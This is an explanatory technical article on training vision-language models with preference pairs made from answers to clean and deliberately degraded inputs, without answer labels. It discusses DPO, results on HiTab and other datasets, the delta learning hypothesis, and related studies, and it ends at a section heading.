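# Learning preferences from clean and degraded inputs without answer labels

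## What the method does and the terms it needs

Learning preferences from clean and degraded inputs is a way of improving an AI model after its main training without anyone grading its answers. The model answers the same question twice, once from the original input and once from a copy that developers have deliberately degraded, for example by shrinking or blurring it. Further training then raises the probability of the answer from the original relative to the answer from the degraded copy. Most published work applies the method to models that answer questions about images.

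### One table, two answers

*HiTab* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) contains 10,672 questions about tables with nested headings from statistical reports and Wikipedia. One table, from the US National Science Foundation, shows how full-time graduate students in science and engineering paid for their studies in 2017. A question about it reads: "What are the percentages of master's students and doctoral students who are self-supported?" The answers, 66.6 and 9.9, are in the row "Self-support". The table has three columns headed "Percent", so a reader must also find the ones under "Master's" and "Doctoral".

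In *VisualDeltas*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned HiTab's tables into images and had one model answer each question from two versions of the image. One version is full size, and the other is reduced to 10% of the width and height, which leaves 1% of the pixels. If the full image of a 25-row table is 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high, the smaller copy is 100 by 80. Each row is then about three pixels high, which makes almost every digit unreadable.

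Suppose, for illustration, that the model answers "66.6% and 9.9%" from the full-size image and "33.4% and 90.1%" from the small one. The second set of figures comes from the next row down, "All sources of support". The developers store the question, the full-size image and both answers, with the first marked "chosen" and the second marked "rejected". The two marked answers are called a preference pair. The small image was needed only to produce the second answer, so it isn't used in training. During training, the model receives the full-size image and the question, and each update favors the chosen answer over the rejected one.

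The developers never looked up the right answers. If the model had misread the large image and guessed correctly from the small one, they would have unknowingly stored the wrong answer as the chosen one. The method therefore depends on this happening less often than the reverse.

The full-size table is the clean input, and the shrunken copy is the degraded input. The model's answers to them are the clean-input answer and the degraded-input answer. The degradation strength here is 0.1, the fraction of the width and height that remains, so a smaller number means more degradation.

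Someone with the correct answers could sort the pairs into three kinds. An informative pair has a right clean-input answer and a wrong degraded-input answer, as in the table example. An inverted pair has a wrong clean-input answer and a right degraded-input answer. In a tied pair, both answers are right or both are wrong. The accuracy gap is the model's accuracy on clean inputs minus its accuracy on degraded ones. Tied pairs add equally to both accuracies, so the gap equals the share of informative pairs minus the share of inverted pairs. We therefore cannot determine the share of inverted pairs from the gap alone. A gap of 30 percentage points could mean 30% informative and no inverted pairs, or 45% informative and 15% inverted.

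### The model and its earlier training

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes its usual three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers. A projection network converts those numbers into visual tokens, which have the same form as the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model processes. The language model then takes the visual tokens and the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

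At every step the language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the image and the question), $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before $y_t$. The letter $\pi$ stands for the model as a source of probabilities, which researchers often call the policy.

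Before any preference training, developers normally put such a model through supervised fine-tuning: they supply questions with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the stage that teaches formatting and the basic ability to follow instructions. It works token by token toward one given answer. Preference training works on whole answers, and it also shows the model what to avoid. Lambert calls the loss behind it contrastive, meaning that it comes from comparing two or more examples and not from each one separately. (A loss is the number that training tries to make smaller.)

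Training a model to imitate its own unselected answers would achieve almost nothing, because the model already produces such answers. Something outside the model has to determine which answers it imitates. In the supervised runs that Huang and colleagues use for comparison, the model imitates only the clean-input answers that match the correct ones. A preference pair doesn't require checking answers against the correct ones, only a second answer that is probably worse.

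### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

The standard way to train on preference pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for comparisons made by people. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of choices between two things. The model supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, its reward, and that a higher score makes an answer more likely to win a comparison:

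$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The left side is the probability that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$, given the prompt $x$, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of those two answers. The subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

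Before DPO, developers would fit a separate reward model to human comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward model is unnecessary. For any reward function, the policy that best balances reward against drift is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

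where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. Maximizing the probability of the observed preferences then amounts to minimizing the DPO loss:

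$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[d_\theta(y_w) - d_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

where $d_\theta(y)$ is the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability now over its probability at the start:

$$d_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the setting of the table example, the symbols mean the following:

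- $x$ is the question together with the clean image. It is the same for both answers.
- $y_w$ is the chosen (clean-input) answer and $y_l$ the rejected (degraded-input) answer.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of pairs in it, so the loss is an average over all of them.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
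- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
- $\beta$ is a positive number. A larger value holds the model closer to the reference model.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The reference model gives each answer its own baseline. A long answer has a far lower probability than a short one because its probability is the product of more factors, so comparing raw probabilities would mostly compare lengths. The ratios in the loss instead measure how much each answer's probability has changed since the start of training.

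At the first step the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the method, sets $\beta$ to 0.1. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the number inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (0.693 + 0.693)$, about 0.139. The loss falls only to about 0.626, and the pair still affects training nearly as strongly as it did at the first step.

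Rafailov and colleagues show that each update pushes the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, with more weight when the model ranks the rejected answer higher by the ratios above. This makes sense for human comparisons, because training then concentrates on the pairs where the model disagrees with people. In the label-free method, a rule chooses the answer instead of people, and no term in the loss represents correctness. An inverted pair, in which the chosen answer is the wrong one, therefore gets more weight when the model has moved toward the right answer.

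### What "label-free" leaves out

The label-free rule marks the clean-input answer as chosen in every pair. It requires no correct answers, no person or model to judge which answer is better, and no stronger model to write good answers for the weaker one to copy, all of which cost money. Zhu and colleagues cite a price of $3,000 for 10,000 examples with human evaluation, and Deng and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 6,000 image descriptions from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's model for images, would cost about $200.

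Some methods that distort images still need answer labels. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (February 2024), Zhou, Cui and colleagues used noisy images to produce bad answers, but took their chosen answers from an existing dataset of correct ones. They had GPT-4V add errors to those correct answers to make more bad ones. Huang and colleagues also test a label-based variant of their own method, which uses the correct answers to select only the informative pairs.

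Label-free training still needs inputs and useful questions about them. HiTab's questions came from an annotation project that took 18 students and graduates 2,400 hours. A label-free run on HiTab needs the questions they wrote but not the answers they recorded. Zhu and colleagues improved LLaVA-1.5 using questions from LLaVA665k, a collection whose answers the model had already trained on during supervised fine-tuning. So "label-free" describes only the preference stage, and developers still need some labeled questions to check whether that stage worked.

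The method also needs a model that is already competent, because the model writes both answers in each pair. If it cannot read a table at full size, its chosen answers will be no better than its rejected ones. Huang and colleagues start from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with downloadable weights. Lambert says that training on human feedback also needs a strong starting point and cannot solve every problem alone.

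### Where the idea came from

The method adapts an idea from visual contrastive learning, in which a network learns about images without labels by treating altered views of one image as equivalent. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, February 2020) introduced SimCLR, which crops, recolors and blurs each image in two random ways and trains the network to represent the two results alike and other images differently. In April 2024, Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of alteration in their method, SeVa, but made the answer to the altered view the negative example. They point out that the contrastive loss with a single negative has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. Only the formulas are similar, since SimCLR scores representations of images and SeVa scores written answers. SeVa also does not train the model to see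 the two images as different, because the altered image never appears in training. Some of SeVa's alterations, such as mirror-flipping, do not lower a picture's quality in any ordinary sense. VisualDeltas, in March 2026, made quality the explicit source of the preference, assuming that a better view leads to a better answer, and treated the amount of degradation as an adjustable setting.

Other work has changed what goes on each side of the pair. In May 2024, Deng and colleagues had a model describe images, using a careful step-by-step prompt for the chosen description and either a corrupted image or a prompt that encouraged made-up details for the rejected one. Image quality was therefore only part of the difference. Zhang, Li and colleagues built two kinds of pair in *P²-DPO* (June 2026). The first pairs a chosen answer from a clean image with a rejected answer from a noisy copy. In the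 second, the chosen answer comes from the image plus an enlarged crop of its most relevant region, and the rejected answer comes from the image with that region partly erased.

*Same Semantics, Different Paths* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) applies the scheme to long texts that developers turn into page images to save computation. The answer from the plain text is chosen, and the answer from the page image is rejected. Here $x$ in the DPO loss contains the weaker input, the page image, because the finished model will have to read page images.

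## When the degraded-input answer is worse, and when it is not

The label-free rule assumes that the degraded-input answer is worse. This is reliably true only under four conditions:

1. The question depends on detail that the degradation removes. The HiTab question about self-supported students does, but "What is this table about?" might not.
2. The model uses that detail when it is there. A model that answers from a general idea of how students pay for their studies gains nothing from a sharp image.
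3. Losing the detail changes the answer. The model might still arrive at the same figure by guessing, or by working it out from text that remains readable.
4. The change is for the worse. A wrong answer can turn into another wrong answer, or into the right one.

If the detail is irrelevant, unused or easy to replace, the two answers are equally good on average, and only chance makes one right and the other wrong.

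### A count on 1,584 table questions

Huang and colleagues measured how often the rule is right on HiTab's 1,584 test questions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL answered each question once at full size and once at 10% size. Comparing both answers with the correct one gave these totals:

| | Degraded-input answer right | Degraded-input answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-input answer right | 456 (28.8%) | 607 (38.3%) | 1,063 (67.1%) |
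| Clean-input answer wrong | 73 (4.6%) | 448 (28.3%) | 521 (32.9%) |
| Total | 529 (33.4%) | 1,055 (66.6%) | 1,584 |

Of the 1,584 pairs, 607 (38.3%) are informative, 73 (4.6%) are inverted and 904 (57.1%) are tied. The accuracy gap is the informative share minus the inverted share, or 33.7 points.

Correctness can rank the two answers only in the informative and inverted pairs, 680 in all. The rule prefers the correct answer in 607 of them, or 89.3%. That is good for a rule that needs no answer labels, but it leaves out the tied pairs, which make up 57% of the total and whose answers are equally correct or incorrect. A model may still improve if the rule is right only on average, but most pairs are tied and contribute nothing to that average.

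### What tied pairs can hide

Tied pairs still affect training, since the DPO loss doesn't depend on whether answers are correct. Only a pair of identical answers has no effect, because its two terms cancel. The effect of the other tied pairs depends on how their answers differ.

Huang and colleagues overstate when they write that pairs with two wrong answers "provide no useful information", because they grade HiTab by exact match, which marks near misses wrong. The correct answer in the graduate-student example is 66.6 and 9.9. If the model answered "66.6 and 9.8" from the full-size table and "33.4 and 90.1" from the small one, both answers would count as wrong, but the first is clearly better, and the label-free rule would prefer it.

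It can also rank a tied pair badly. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) asked seven current models 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos. Each question included an option saying that the image did not show enough detail to tell. They then looked at the questions a model got right from enlarged tiles of the photo but wrong from the whole photo. The Claude and Gemini models chose "not enough detail" in about half of these cases. In the rest, the Gemini models were always confident in their wrong answers, while the Claude models mostly were not.

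Suppose the model guesses confidently but wrongly from the clean image, and says the text is illegible when given the degraded one. Grading by correctness treats the two answers as tied. Many users would prefer the second, but the label-free rule trains the model against it. This does no harm when the text is legible in the clean image, since the model should then answer the question. When even the clean image is too poor to read, the rule encourages guessing.

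The 456 pairs with two right answers are puzzling too. The model got a third of HiTab's questions right at 10% size. Huang and colleagues describe accuracy at that size as close to random chance, but most of HiTab's questions have open answers, for which chance is close to zero. The model probably could not read much of the text. In another of Vohra and Xu's tests, which works like an optician's letter chart, the models needed capital letters 4 to 6 pixels tall to read half the codes on the smallest images. Capitals would have to be 40 to 60 pixels tall in the original table to be that tall in the copy. Some tables may have print that large. Other questions may ask which of two groups is bigger, which a model can guess correctly half the time, or concern facts it already knows.

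### Are inverted pairs just luck?

Huang and colleagues doubt that the 73 inverted pairs are real cases of a worse image leading to a better answer. They attribute the pairs to "estimation errors" in one place and to lucky guesses or noise in another. This is plausible, since a model that samples its words at random can answer the same question differently each time, but confirming it would take more than one answer per image.

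Suppose that over many attempts the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ from the clean input and $q$ from the degraded input. If it gives one independent answer from each, then

$$P(\text{informative}) = p(1-q), \qquad P(\text{inverted}) = (1-p)\,q$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5, the degradation makes no difference to accuracy, yet a quarter of the pairs are inverted and another quarter are informative. If $p$ is 0 and $q$ is 1, every pair is inverted, and chance plays no part. The 73 inverted pairs could therefore come from about 292 questions that the model gets right half the time with either image, or from 73 questions that it always gets wrong at full size and right at 10%. If chance produced the inverted pairs, it also produced some of the informative ones.

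*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two sources of variation. Prediction noise is the variation between repeated answers to one question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. When Wang compared pairs of language models on the same questions, prediction noise was typically larger. Wang compared models, not images, but the results show how much a single answer can mislead. Huang and colleagues' results may also show prediction noise. They report an accuracy of 67.93% at full size in their main results and 67.11% in the count above, a net difference of 13 questions. If the settings were the same, the model's answers changed from run to run.

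The accuracy gap is 33.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points by Wang's method for paired comparisons, so the gap itself is not in doubt. Individual pairs are less certain, but repeated sampling would reduce that uncertainty. The model could answer each of the 73 questions another 20 times from each image. If an inversion was luck, the new answers from the full-size image would be correct at least as often as those from the small one, whereas a stable inversion would persist. This comparison must exclude the original answers because they were used to select the questions.

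Stable inversions do exist. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested eleven vision-language models on 112 generated pictures, each hiding a word or an object in the overall pattern of an ordinary scene, such as a city street. When asked what else the full-size pictures contained, the models found the hidden content 0% to 5% of the time. When the pictures were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels, the same models found it 91% to 100% of the time. Shrinking removes the fine texture that masks the larger shape. If developers built label-free pairs from these pictures and questions, the degraded-input answer would be the correct one in nearly every pair with one right and one wrong answer.

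An inversion can also be stable when the degraded image is no easier to see. Many vision encoders cut an image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide. Resizing the image moves its contents relative to the patch boundaries, so a digit that was split between two patches may end up in one. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) studied such effects by enlarging images or adding blank margins, which removes no content. Several models became more accurate at 1.5 times the original size and then less accurate at larger sizes. The paper also scores rescued answers as the fraction of initially wrong answers that become right after the change. The same calculation on the HiTab count gives 73 out of 521, or 14%, although shrinking, unlike enlarging, also removes detail. A patch effect would recur in every sample, so repeated sampling would not reveal it as an accident.

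A degradation sometimes improves a model's overall score. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added noise, blur, snow or fog to the images in several benchmarks. On MathVista, a set of visual math problems, fog raised the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B from 26.5% to 30.7%. This made the accuracy gap negative, so inverted pairs would have outnumbered informative ones. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photos, every degradation lowered the same model's accuracy. No degradation improved any of the seven scores for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smaller of the two models that Huang and colleagues train.

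Luck is therefore still the best explanation for most of the inverted pairs in HiTab. Shrinking a table doesn't reveal a number that was hidden at full size, and Qwen2.5-VL shows no general benefit from worse images in the available results. Patch effects could account for some of the 73. Vohra and Xu saw similar reversals in current models. Each model answered 8 to 37 of the 601 questions correctly from the whole photo but incorrectly from the more detailed tiles. Vohra and Xu also collected only one answer per question and setting, and they treat these reversals as a sign of chance.

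### The accuracy gap on five datasets

How much the clean input helps depends on the kind of image. Huang and colleagues tested the untrained 7B model on five datasets at both sizes:

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy at full size (%) | Accuracy at 10% size (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | Tables with nested headings | 67.93 | 33.46 | 34.47 |
| WikiTQ | Wikipedia tables | 66.40 | 40.00 | 26.40 |
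| VQA | Everyday photos | 60.00 | 50.55 | 9.45 |
| GQA | Photos, with questions about objects and their relations | 39.95 | 33.40 | 6.55 |
| MathVision | Math problems with diagrams | 24.87 | 23.95 | 0.92 |

Shrinking the image halves the model's accuracy on HiTab but reduces it by only about a sixth on VQA and GQA. A photo of 640 by 480 pixels becomes 64 by 48, which is often enough to show that a bus is red but not to show a column of figures. Many questions in the photo datasets therefore don't depend on the detail that shrinking removes.

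On MathVision the gap is under one point, which may be chance, and very different sets of pairs could produce it. If the model nearly always gave the same answer at both sizes, almost every pair would be tied. If being right at one size were unrelated to being right at the other, 18.9% of pairs would be informative and 18.0% inverted, so the rule would rank 51% of the rankable pairs correctly, which is close to chance. In both cases, choosing the clean-input answer barely favors correct answers.

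Huang and colleagues attribute this to MathVision's images, which are mostly simple diagrams and cleanly printed expressions. A small copy still shows what the model needs, and the difficulty lies in the reasoning. They also found that accuracy on MathVision stays nearly flat at the sizes in between, which fits this explanation. But a model that ignored the diagrams would produce the same flat result. Running the problems without images would help to tell the two explanations apart. The model's low accuracy also limits the gap, because it gets three out of four problems wrong at full size, and a wrong clean-input answer can never be part of an informative pair.

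### Right answers that do not come from the image

Models often answer questions about images correctly without seeing the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) gave four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six benchmarks without the images, and did not mention that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. In a separate test with no images, leading models confidently described an image more than 60% of the time.

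The 70% to 80% figure includes lucky guesses, which are common on multiple-choice questions, but luck doesn't explain all of it. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could evidently infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions and patterns in the dataset.

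Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing without Looking* that models use images, but often only roughly. They tested open models on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a particular object is in a picture. Without an image, accuracy fell nearly to chance, but deleting three quarters of the visual tokens lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points for two of the models. Lan and colleagues also edited pictures to replace the object in question with something unrelated. In 27% to 63% of cases, the models still answered that the original object was there, apparently based on the rest of the scene.

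A model that relies on the general scene will often give the same answer from the clean and degraded inputs, which produces a tie. Lan and colleagues found that hiding the object reduced the model's preference for "yes" over "no", often without reversing it. This loss of confidence usually doesn't show in a preference pair, which contains only the finished answers.

A pair can also look better than it is. Suppose a model detects a player in a picture and infers that there is a baseball glove, and there happens to be one. Given a badly blurred copy, it fails to detect the player and answers that there is no glove. The pair is informative, and even a developer with the correct answers would keep it. But training on it rewards inferring gloves from players, which will produce errors on other pictures.

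An answer's text doesn't show whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares a model's answer with the one it gives when the image is missing, and uses the comparison to label answers that probably did not depend on the image. The label is only a proxy, because a model may use the image and still give the same answer it would have guessed without it.

An image that is clean on the developer's computer may be degraded by the time the model receives it, because online services sometimes shrink images first. The model then can't use the lost detail. Vohra and Xu give the example of a car 20 pixels wide in a photo of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. When the photo reaches Claude, the car is about 6 pixels wide.

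### Rejected answers that were correct

The opposite problem occurs when a supposedly bad answer is true. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with APASI, a method for reducing made-up details in image descriptions. The chosen answer is the model's own description of an image. For the rejected answer, APASI replaces some of the description's sentences with new ones that the same model writes without seeing the image, which is the most extreme case of a degraded input.

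In one version of the experiment, the model continued the description freely from the sentences before the gap. One picture showed a man with a kite, and the preceding text mentioned both. Without the image, the model wrote that the kite was flying high in the sky. Lu and colleagues judged this sentence correct, so the rejected description contained no added error.

Training on pairs from this version made LLaVA-v1.5-7B worse. The share of its descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object rose from 51.0% to 66.7%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to rejected sentences that were not reliably false. The kite example fits that explanation, but counting the true sentences among those rejected would test it better.

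The full APASI method makes an error much more likely by starting each replacement sentence with a phrase such as "There is a table", naming an object that often appears alongside the ones in the description but that the description does not mention. With these pairs, the share of descriptions with absent objects fell to 38.1%. It fell only to 44.4% with randomly chosen objects, so plausible errors were more useful than arbitrary ones. The replacement sentence can still be true, because APASI checks the object against the description and not the picture, and the model may have failed to mention a table that was there.

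Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, are more concerned that pairs make too little use of the image. They argue that a model's answers can follow language habits even when the image is in front of it, so generating both answers with the model itself is not enough. Their method, ViPSy, adds a visual cue, which is a written summary of what the picture contains. The steps are as follows:

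1. The model describes the image several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each description.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each new picture with the original and notes what they have in common. It combines these notes into the cue.
3. The original model writes eight descriptions of the image with the help of the cue.
4. The larger model picks a description that fits the image well as the chosen answer and one that fits it less well as the rejected answer.

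During training the model receives only the original image and the prompt, so it doesn't need the cue afterward.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Nam and Jeong's average hallucination score (lower is better) fell from 25.24 before training to 7.14 after training on pairs built without cues, and to 3.72 with cues. The cues roughly halved the remaining score, but most of the improvement came without them. A much larger model writes ViPSy's cues and judges the descriptions, so the method is not label-free. Some of the benefit may come from that model's more accurate visual perception, and the experiment does not test whether cues would help when a fixed rule picks the clean-input answer.

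## Why partly wrong pairs can still improve a model

The label-free rule marks some wrong answers as chosen, and a model gains little from imitating its own answers anyway. But preference training also uses the rejected answers, and Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn more from the difference between two answers than from the better answer alone. Huang and colleagues built VisualDeltas on this idea.

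### The hypothesis

The "delta" is the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected answer. According to the hypothesis, there are natural preference pairs for which both of these statements are true:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what the model can already do, so imitating it would not help and might do harm.
2. Preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen answer.

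Suppose a mediocre solution to a math problem includes a check of the arithmetic and a worse solution does not. A strong model gains nothing by copying the mediocre solution, but it can learn from the contrast to check its own arithmetic more often. The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, not that a pair will help whenever its chosen answer is better than its rejected one.

### Three experiments

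The first experiment measured quality by the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, write answers with an exact number of bold sections, and then trained the same model on them. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 sections when a prompt asked for bold sections, so answers with two or three counted as worse than its usual output.

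| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Sections written afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO, reversed | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO, no difference | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

The two controls show that the increase came from the difference between the answers, not from DPO itself. But 81 sections is no better for a reader. The model had begun to turn almost every word into a heading because nothing in the pairs indicated where to stop.

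The second experiment is the closest to the clean-and-degraded method, because the model in training also wrote the chosen answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a related 3B model each answered 50,000 prompts, and Geng and colleagues trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered it to 63.2, and supervised fine-tuning on the 8B model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is small and has no error bars, but the reversed run makes it more credible, since the same answers with the preferences reversed led to a score 1.1 points lower.

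The third experiment was a full-scale comparison with Tülu 3, an open model with a published training recipe. Tülu 3's preference data contains answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored those answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model but took every chosen answer from Qwen2.5-3B and every rejected one from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training on these pairs raised the model's average score over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on Tülu 3's own data raised it to 63.0.

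The 3B model averaged 57.5, almost the same as the starting model, but their scores differed widely on some benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 3B model scored 63.1 and the starting model 31.2. Training raised the starting model's score to 42.6, so the student may simply have learned from better answers here. GSM8K, a set of school math problems, is a cleaner example. When Geng and colleagues used 3B and 1B Llama models as the two sources, the student's score rose from 76.0 to 81.5, although the 3B model scored only 75.7.

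### When the difference was not enough

The third experiment assumed that the larger model's answer is always better, just as the label-free method assumes this of the answer from the clean input. GPT-4o judged the pairs of 3B and 1.5B answers and agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time. Roughly one label in five was open to dispute, with no visible harm to the results: training on GPT-4o's choices gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. The 80.5% is not comparable with the 89.3% for HiTab's rankable pairs, because GPT-4o's preferences are not a count of correct answers.

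Geng and colleagues then paired seven Qwen2.5 models in all 21 possible ways. The student's gains grew with the gap between GPT-4o's ratings of the two models, then leveled off once the gap reached about 0.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. The student got worse when answers from the 72B model were chosen over answers from the 32B or 14B model. In both runs, the chosen and the rejected answers became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good answers. Clean-and-degraded pairs avoid this problem because the student writes both answers, but the two failures show that a better chosen answer does not guarantee a gain.

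Later results are mixed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained a newer student, Qwen3-8B, on pairs from models that were all weaker than it. The most useful pair of models raised its average on reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, says its developers first tried to improve their preference data by using stronger models for all the answers. This gained nothing, probably because the chosen and rejected answers had become too similar. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) puts more weight on the quality of the chosen answers. It argues that making the rejected ones still worse adds little once the contrast is sufficient, which fits the plateau that Geng and colleagues found.

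In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), training OLMo2-1B on judged answers from many models raised its average score by 4.80 points, while training on answers from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 on average. Curci and colleagues attribute the weaker result to features that reveal which model wrote an answer. If 80% of the larger model's answers contain bullet points and 30% of the smaller model's do, a program that looks only for bullet points and guesses when there is a tie will identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models won't change that figure, and the student can reduce its loss by learning to write bullet points. Answers from clean and degraded inputs also come from a fixed pair of sources, so they carry the same risk.

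Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a different reason for caution in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of math solutions in all four combinations of right and wrong. Training it to prefer right solutions over wrong ones worked best and raised its math average from about 71.1% to 73.0%, but training it to prefer wrong over right also raised the average. These reversed pairs cannot teach a model which answers are correct, so at least some of the gain must have come from something else, such as the quality of the reasoning or a general effect of further training. Higher accuracy after label-free training therefore does not prove that the rule ranked the answers correctly.

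### A theorem for linear classifiers

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in machine learning. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution. A model $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights, and its answer is "yes" if the weighted sum $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is zero or more and "no" otherwise. The correct answers come from an unknown model of the same kind, $\theta^*$, called the truth here.

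A model's answers depend only on the direction of its weights, so its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the truth:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\alpha, \qquad \alpha = \cos(\theta,\theta^*)$$

When the cosine is 1, the two directions are identical and every answer is right. Accuracy falls to 79.5% at a cosine of 0.8 and 66.7% at 0.5. At 0, the directions are at right angles and the model does no better than guessing.

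The theorem concerns a student $\theta_0$ and two teachers. For every input, teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen answer and teacher $\theta_r$ the rejected one. The three models' cosines with the truth are $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$, and the only requirement so far is that $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$. The student is trained to prefer the chosen answer. As in DPO, identical answers cancel, so the student learns only from inputs on which the teachers disagree. With all three models scaled to length 1, the average update moves the student in the direction $\theta_c-\theta_r$.

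Each model consists of a part that points along the truth and a part at right angles to it, which represents its errors. Subtracting one teacher from the other leaves $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$ along the truth. That number is positive however poor the two teachers are, which is why weak teachers can still point a strong student in a useful direction. The subtraction also leaves a mixture of the teachers' errors. Condition C1 says when the useful part outweighs the errors:

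$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle > 0$$

Here $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the error parts of the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. The second term does harm when the chosen teacher shares more of the student's errors than the rejected teacher does, because training then reinforces those errors. If C1 holds, $d$ is large enough and training stops in time, the student improves with high probability. It can improve even if it was already better than both teachers.

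To show that C1 is easy to satisfy, Geng and colleagues assume that the teachers' errors point in random directions. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the second term is close to zero. For example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with 70% and 60% accuracy would improve a student with 80% accuracy.

### When the student is its own teacher

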